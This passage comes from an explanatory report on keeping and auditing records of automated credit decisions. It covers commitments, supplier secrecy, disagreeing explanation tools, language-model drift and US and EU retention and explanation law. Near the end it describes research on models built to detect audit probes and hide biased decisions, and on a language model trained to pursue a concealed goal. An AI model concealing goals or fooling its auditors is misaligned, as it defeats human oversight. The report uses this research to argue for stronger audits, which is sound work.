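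That is only about one decision in 5,000, but the processors affected different groups of people. The overlap Zhang and Chu report implies that about 22 people were in both. A lender could therefore have the right model and data and still get a different answer for an applicant very close to the cut-off. Larger changes to the setup had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger model in a compressed format, it selected 54 percent of people in an employment task instead of 45 percent.

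Kroll and colleagues warn that a log is an ordinary computer file, which people can rewrite to show events that never happened. One protection is a cryptographic commitment. The lender uses a program to calculate a short code and a secret key from the file, and immediately publishes the code or gives it to a regulator. The code reveals nothing about the file's contents. If a dispute arises, the lender hands over the file and the key, and anyone can check that they match the code. They would not match if someone had changed even one digit of Dana's income.

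A commitment proves that nobody has changed the file since the lender calculated the code, but not that the file was accurate. If a reviewer enters "documents checked" without opening the documents, the commitment proves only that this false entry hasn't been changed since.

### Scores from outside suppliers

Bureaus and software companies often sell a lender the score but keep its workings secret, as SCHUFA did, so the lender has no copy of the model to save. The supplier may also replace the model without the lender changing anything.

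Many American mortgage lenders depend on outside suppliers in this way. Han examined 24.4 million applications to 4,487 lenders in six states between 2019 and 2023. Two underwriting systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies handled between 78 and 90 percent of all automated evaluations each year. More than a third of the lenders ran over 99 percent of their evaluations through a single system. These figures don't show whether the suppliers kept old versions of their systems, but if one of them didn't, many lenders would be unable to rerun their past decisions.

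The lender can at least store exactly what it sent to the supplier and what came back, including the score, the reasons and any version number. These records are enough to show how the lender used the score, but the lender needs the supplier's help to check the score itself. Cobbe and her co-authors therefore recommend arrangements that let a customer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A useful contract would require the supplier to keep each version working and rerun old cases on request.

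Kroll and colleagues describe a way to check a secret model without seeing it. The supplier makes separate commitments to the model, the applicant's data and the score. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the model or the data, that the model produces that score from that data. The proof would show that the supplier had followed its own method, but the method could still be poor. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques can be inefficient for some uses.

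### Explanation methods that disagree

If the lender did not save its reasons, it may try to recover them by running an explanation tool on the old model. Common tools can give different answers, even when the lender has the exact model and data it used for the decision.

One reason is that an explanation needs a comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a declined applicant with people who passed. It replaces their values with the applicant's, one group of factors at a time, and averages the effects over every possible order. If a higher score is better, *f*(*x*) is the applicant's score and *f*(*r*) is that of a person who passed, the points lost to each factor add up exactly to the gap:

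*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … = *f*(*r*) − *f*(*x*).

An invented example shows how much the comparison matters. A scoring model subtracts one point for each percent of the credit card limit an applicant uses and adds four points for each year of credit history. One applicant uses 80 percent of the limit and has three years of history.

| Comparison group | Card use | Credit history | Points lost to card use | Points lost to short history |
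|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passed | 30% | 10 years | 50 | 28 |
| People who barely passed | 65% | 9 years | 15 | 24 |

The main reason for the decline is card use in the first row and a short history in the second. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that doesn't record its comparison group can't later show why it gave one reason and not the other. Even when the arithmetic is exact, the lender has to choose some of the notice's wording. If the largest loss comes from a group of credit card factors, the lender could cite a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

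Using different explanation methods adds to the disagreement. Pratama and Tseng compared two popular ones on their loan data. SHAP works much like the calculation above, while LIME makes many small changes to an application and fits a simple formula to the results. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Decline notices usually list only a few reasons, so the choice of method can change which ones appear.

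*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the most and least predictive variables kept similar SHAP rankings across models, while the rankings of those in the middle often changed a lot. If a lender reconstructs its reasons for a decision afterwards, the first reason listed may therefore be more credible than the third or fourth.

Some lenders may use a language model to turn these calculations into plain English, which can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng tried this with an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the model's explanation omitted it. The explanation instead listed the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing as negative factors, although the calculation had counted all three in the applicant's favour. This was one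 case with a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

One recommendation is to run three automatic checks on any explanation from a language model. The explanation should mention only factors that the calculation supplied, say correctly whether each one counted for or against the applicant, and include the one with the largest effect. If it fails any check, the lender can use standard wording instead. These checks compare the text with the calculation, so they wouldn't catch a mistake in the calculation itself.

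### Language models on a rerun

Lenders can also use a language model in the decision, for example to summarise bank statements for a reviewer or recommend an outcome. Rerunning a language model reproduces the original output less reliably than rerunning a traditional scoring model.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on the same financial tasks, 16 times under each set of conditions. The tasks included answering questions about company filings and writing database queries, but not credit decisions. With the setting for random variation at zero, two small models produced identical output every time, while a much larger one, with 120 billion parameters, did so only 12.5 percent of the time.

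Two differently worded summaries can support the same decision, so identical wording is a stricter test than a lender needs. Han compared decisions instead, using 32 invented cases in credit, trading, money laundering and investment. A small model running on a local computer gave the same answer in all 320 runs. Two larger models, run on their supplier's computers, each gave a different answer once, one in 320 runs and the other in 960. In one of these exceptions, the model referred a credit application it had otherwise approved and gave a plausible reason, a single late payment.

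New versions caused more changes. Han ran the 32 cases on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days, less time than passed between Dana's decline and her complaint. The second release matched the first on every case, but agreement later fell to 29 of 32. The third and fourth releases also differed on which cases had changed. In the meantime, the supplier withdrew the setting that controls random variation, so a lender that had recorded it could no longer use it.

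How a lender organises the models also matters. Han compared a single AI agent with a chain of ten agents that used the same model. The two agreed on only 16 of 32 cases, although each gave consistent answers when rerun. A chain of 40 agents reproduced its decisions fairly well, partly because it had stopped distinguishing between cases. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared. A high rate of matching reruns is therefore weak evidence that a system assessed each case individually.

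The safest course is to save the language model's original output and treat any rerun as secondary evidence. If Dana's reviewer read a summary that left out the letter about the car loan, a new summary that mentions it would make the reviewer look careless. For multi-step AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-resistant logs of the inputs, the tools the agent used and the results. Khatchadourian and Franco also log the software versions, the model's settings and the version of every source document, because a model that looks up information may find something different the next time.

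### The cost and privacy risk of keeping so much

Storage is probably the smaller part of the cost. If each application takes 5 megabytes, the hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a week would add 2.6 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The lender needs only one copy of each model and set of rules, because thousands of records can refer to the same version. But keeping old models working takes skilled staff, and Han expects full records to make systems slower and less flexible.

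Cobbe and her co-authors warn against recording everything, because an auditor may be unable to find the important facts among thousands of screen recordings and mouse movements. They suggest keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. For Dana's application, a list of the documents the reviewer opened would answer the main question, and a video of the reviewer's screen would add little.

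The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The record contains payslips, bank statements and details of debts, often from applicants the lender turned down. A thief could use it for identity fraud, and Cobbe and her co-authors add that police or surveillance agencies may want it. They recommend encryption, strict limits on access and a log of everyone who looks at the records. The law determines how long the lender may or must keep the records.

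A lender could sometimes delete a document and keep only its commitment and key. If Dana later produced the same digital file, an auditor could confirm that it was the one the lender had received. This would protect her privacy but make her responsible for keeping the evidence. A new scan of the original letter wouldn't match. The lender could no longer check the document without her copy, so this method suits files that it is unlikely to need again.

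Detailed records also affect the people who create them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some said that colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A lender can reduce that temptation by letting reviewers record that they ran out of time, and it could also use those entries to find where reviews are failing.

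## Who can obtain the records, and for how long

A full record of Dana's declined application would show that the bank counted a car loan she had already paid off. The record can help her only if someone willing to act on it sees it before the bank deletes it.

### Access inside and outside the lender

| Party | What they can demand | Grounds for refusing them |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's reviewer | Whatever the lender chooses to show | Applicants' privacy, a supplier's secrecy |
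| Internal auditor | The lender's own records | A supplier's secrecy |
| Outside auditor | What the contract with the lender allows | Anything outside the contract, including trade secrets and personal data |
| Supervisor | Nearly everything relevant to its task | In the US, the results of certain voluntary tests |
| Applicant | In the US, the main reasons for a denial. In the EU, a copy of their own data and, for automated decisions, an explanation | Trade secrets, other people's data |

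Reviewers have no general right to see a file. The European rules on human involvement help them indirectly, because a bank that hides the relevant data from its reviewers can hardly claim that their involvement is meaningful.

Internal auditors can see more, because under the EBA's guidelines on internal governance a bank should give them unrestricted access to its records. But they can't inspect a scoring model that the bank never received from its supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to secure rights of access and audit in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. That should cover a decision engine that a software company runs for the bank, but whether it covers a score bought from a credit bureau is less clear.

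An outside auditor's access to the records depends on the contract, most of which the lender writes. A researcher or journalist without a contract has no right to the records.

Supervisors can usually see the most. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. American bank examiners have similarly wide powers, with one exception that matters for testing reviewers. Under the Federal Reserve's commentary on Regulation B, a lender can withhold the results of some voluntary tests of its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It can do so only if it corrects any likely violation and the test produces facts that it could not have found in its loan files, as a test with fictitious applicants does.

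Most of the tests described earlier would not qualify for the privilege. A lender that plants mistyped incomes to see how many its reviewers catch is measuring accuracy, not compliance with that Act, and an analysis of past overrides uses only existing files. An examiner could ask for the results of both, which may make a cautious lender reluctant to do either. Planting matched files that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity probably would qualify. The lender could show those results to an outside compliance auditor and still keep them from federal examiners, although the privilege does not apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law.

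### A complaint two years after the decline

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, requires a US lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, along with the notice, the reasons, and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application. If Dana's bank sent its decline notice on 10 March 2026 and she complains on 10 March 2028, the bank should still have the file, but may delete it on 10 April 2028.

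Dana's complaint does not extend the retention period. The bank must keep the file longer only if it learns that an agency is investigating it or bringing a case against it, or if someone serves it with a lawsuit under the Act. But applicants have five years to sue, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). For almost three of those years, Dana could sue over a decision whose file the bank had lawfully destroyed.

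The rule is also unclear about whether the bank had to keep the most important document, the letter about the car loan that the reviewer never opened. The bank could argue that it did not, because it never used the letter to evaluate Dana's application. Dana could answer that the letter was part of the application itself, which seems the better reading.

Lenders can keep even fewer records of fully automated decisions. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender whose system decides mechanically, using only the information entered into it, to keep that information and discard the rest of the written application. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income, the lender would still have the wrong figure but might no longer have the form that would reveal the error.

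| Rule | What the lender or supplier keeps | Period | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months | One month left |
| Regulation B, most credit to smaller businesses | The same | 12 months | The lender may have deleted it |
| Regulation B, businesses with revenue above $1 million | The same | 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks in time | The lender may have deleted it |
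| AI Act, providers and deployers in general | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | They may have deleted them |
| AI Act, banks and other regulated financial institutions | The same logs, within the documentation that financial services law requires | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |
| GDPR | Personal data | No longer than necessary | Depends on the lender's purpose |

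The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in the spring of 2026, but its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to these periods. Separate rules apply to some small-business lending data.

The AI Act's rules on logs are in Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for deployers, and they apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. An auditor could learn from that documentation how the model was meant to work, but not what it did with Dana's application.

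Unlike Regulation B, the GDPR sets no minimum retention period. It requires a lender to delete personal data it no longer needs, although the lender may keep what it needs to defend itself against legal claims. A German bank could probably justify keeping Dana's file for two years on that ground, since the ordinary limitation period there is three years. Keeping everything indefinitely risks a fine. The EDPB's *Hamburg SA conducts sector wide investigation on credit collection services* describes a company that paid €900,000 for holding a six-digit number of records without a legal basis, some of them five years after it should have deleted them.

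The Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied keeps no records on the applicants it rejects, and attributes this to privacy law. The researchers cite Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which generally requires companies to delete personal information once it has served the purpose they collected it for. The lender seems to read the law strictly, since another lender might argue that checking its declines for mistakes is also a legitimate purpose.

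Loan officers there must write down the reasons for each decision, so the company presumably once had those for its declines. Without them, nobody can investigate a rejected applicant's complaint, estimate how many rejections were wrong, or verify the company's statement that its officers rarely reject people whom the AI would approve. An American lender would have to keep the same files for at least a year, or at least 60 days if the borrower's business was large.

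### The right to an explanation in Europe

The leading European case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

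An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, or had at least not justified withholding more. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to enforce it, although the company had provided nothing new. CK went to the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

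The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires that much. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated.

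Sending the formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A detailed account of every step would not be enough either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the assessment it sent to the operator differed from the favourable one it had described to CK.

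In Dana's case, the bank could give such an explanation by telling her that she would have met its limit if her monthly commitments had been $250 lower. It calculated commitments of $1,970 on an income of $4,000, and its limit was 43 percent of her income, or $1,720. Dana might then realise that the bank had included the $320 car loan, but she would need to see the list of debts to be certain. The CJEU places that list under the separate right to a copy of one's personal data, so an applicant who wants to find an error should ask for both the explanation and the copy.

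The words "actually applied" also make old records important. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision and the CJEU's. By then, a company that had kept its logs for only six months could still have described its general method, but it might not have been able to show what it did with CK's data.

This right to an explanation is clearest for decisions that software makes alone. If a reviewer actually decided Dana's application, the bank could argue that the ruling does not cover her, so better human review could weaken an applicant's claim to an explanation. Other laws cover many of these cases. The consumer credit directive entitles her to an explanation when automated processing formed part of the assessment. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when people base a decision on a high-risk system's output. It entitles the applicant to learn the system's role and the main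 elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for this.

### When a supplier claims secrecy

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to say more because of a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

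This takes the final decision away from the company, but the applicant still may not learn the secret. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for the authorities and disputes over when and how companies should consult them. The authorities will also need staff who can tell whether a formula is valuable or just embarrassing to disclose.

A lender and its supplier may each say that the other has the information an applicant wants. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled on a case in which an energy company had rejected a customer because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority found the automated scoring unlawful and ordered both companies to disclose information.

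### American notices of reasons

In the United States, a lender must give an applicant the principal reasons for a denial or explain how to obtain them. The applicant gets a shorter answer but does not have to argue about trade secrets. The CFPB says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

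Dana's score fell between the two cut-offs and a reviewer then declined her, so the reasons must come from both the score and the reviewer's assessment. Her notice might cite high card balances from the score and excessive obligations in relation to income from the reviewer. She could not learn from either reason that the bank had counted a car loan she no longer had. The European explanation would bring her closer to finding the mistake, but the American notice should reach her much sooner, and she would not need to know which article of a regulation to invoke to get it.

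The lender must give these reasons even if it bought the model and can't see inside it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that a lender can't defend a missing or inaccurate reason by saying its technology is too opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wrote there that its guidance had in many cases conflicted with the wording of the law, but it made no specific objection to this circular. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. But the bureau also announced that it would reduce its enforcement, so an applicant who receives vague reasons may have to rely on a state regulator or a lawsuit.

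### The Hamburg and Berlin fines

Two German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reported in *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, its review of the year's fines, that it had fined an unnamed financial company €492,000. Algorithms had rejected several customers' applications without human involvement, although the customers had good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not meet its duties to inform them. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the company replied with standard text.

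Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over a similar refusal (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023). The customer had a good credit score and a regular high income, and the bank would give only general information about its scoring.

Both authorities imposed penalties for poor explanations, and neither ruled that the applicants should have received a card. The refusals look doubtful, but a lender can have a legitimate reason to refuse someone with a good credit score, such as a policy rule about existing debts. A reviewer who opened these files might have corrected a mistake, or at least learned the reason before the customer asked.

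### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card shows what a supervisor can do with past decisions. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the bank, obtained internal records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

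In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar results. The bank could also identify the reasons for the individual decisions people had complained about, such as differences in credit history between spouses. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Many of those who complained had an approved card with a low limit, and US law generally does not require a lender to give reasons unless it refuses something the applicant requested.

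No applicant could have made that comparison from one decision. But the method doesn't check whether the recorded data are accurate, so the results could still have looked fair if the bank had mistyped the incomes of equal shares of women and men. The department tested for both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. Federal agencies now have less reason to test for disparate impact, because the CFPB's April 2026 rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it.

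An auditor who can also submit test cases can find out what causes a result. Suppose a score adds up *k* factors, each with a fixed weight:

*s*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ.

In a simple scorecard, raising one factor by one unit changes the score by exactly that factor's weight. With 20 factors, 21 test cases are enough to work out the whole formula, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed for simple models. A supplier may therefore resist even limited testing, and an auditor may learn nearly everything about such a scorecard without the supplier's code.

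Complex models are harder to test this way. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss rare failures, can't study a system's parts separately, and may draw misleading conclusions about the reasons for its outputs. They recommend "white-box" access, which lets auditors inspect and modify the model, and "outside-the-box" access to its training data, documentation and internal tests. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection.

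Rare faults show the difference most clearly. If a faulty rule affects one applicant in 2,000, the chance that 1,000 random test cases include even one affected applicant is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 39 percent.

Someone who can read the rules might find it in an afternoon. Inspecting the calculation could also expose an overstated legal fee like Wells Fargo's, and inspecting the training data could reveal that a model had learned to copy past underwriters, as Massachusetts alleged one of Earnest's models had.

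A model can also be built to behave differently when tested. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built biased models, including one on German credit data that decided by gender. These models detected the artificial cases that explanation tools generate and used a harmless factor to decide them, which the tools could then report as the main reason. A lender would have to build such a model deliberately, so an auditor should not expect one often. A test that replays real applications would also be harder to fool.

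Evidence from language models also supports Casper and colleagues' view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model questions failed. A single failure is limited evidence, and a credit model has far fewer places where a goal could be hidden.

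Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the model, because this balances scrutiny against trade secrets, privacy and cost, and that any further access should depend on the question the audit has to answer. This seems sensible for credit. An auditor may need only past decisions and test cases to check whether a cut-off treats two groups differently, but finding out why Dana's score was 668 in March requires the version of the model that produced it.

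None of these kinds of access to the engine would show whether Dana's reviewer opened the letter. A planted case is the closest equivalent to a test query for a reviewer, and a log of the documents the reviewer opened, with the reasons they wrote at the time, comes closest to looking inside the model. An outside auditor should ask for both in the contract, because a lender that agrees to open its model may not think to offer them.
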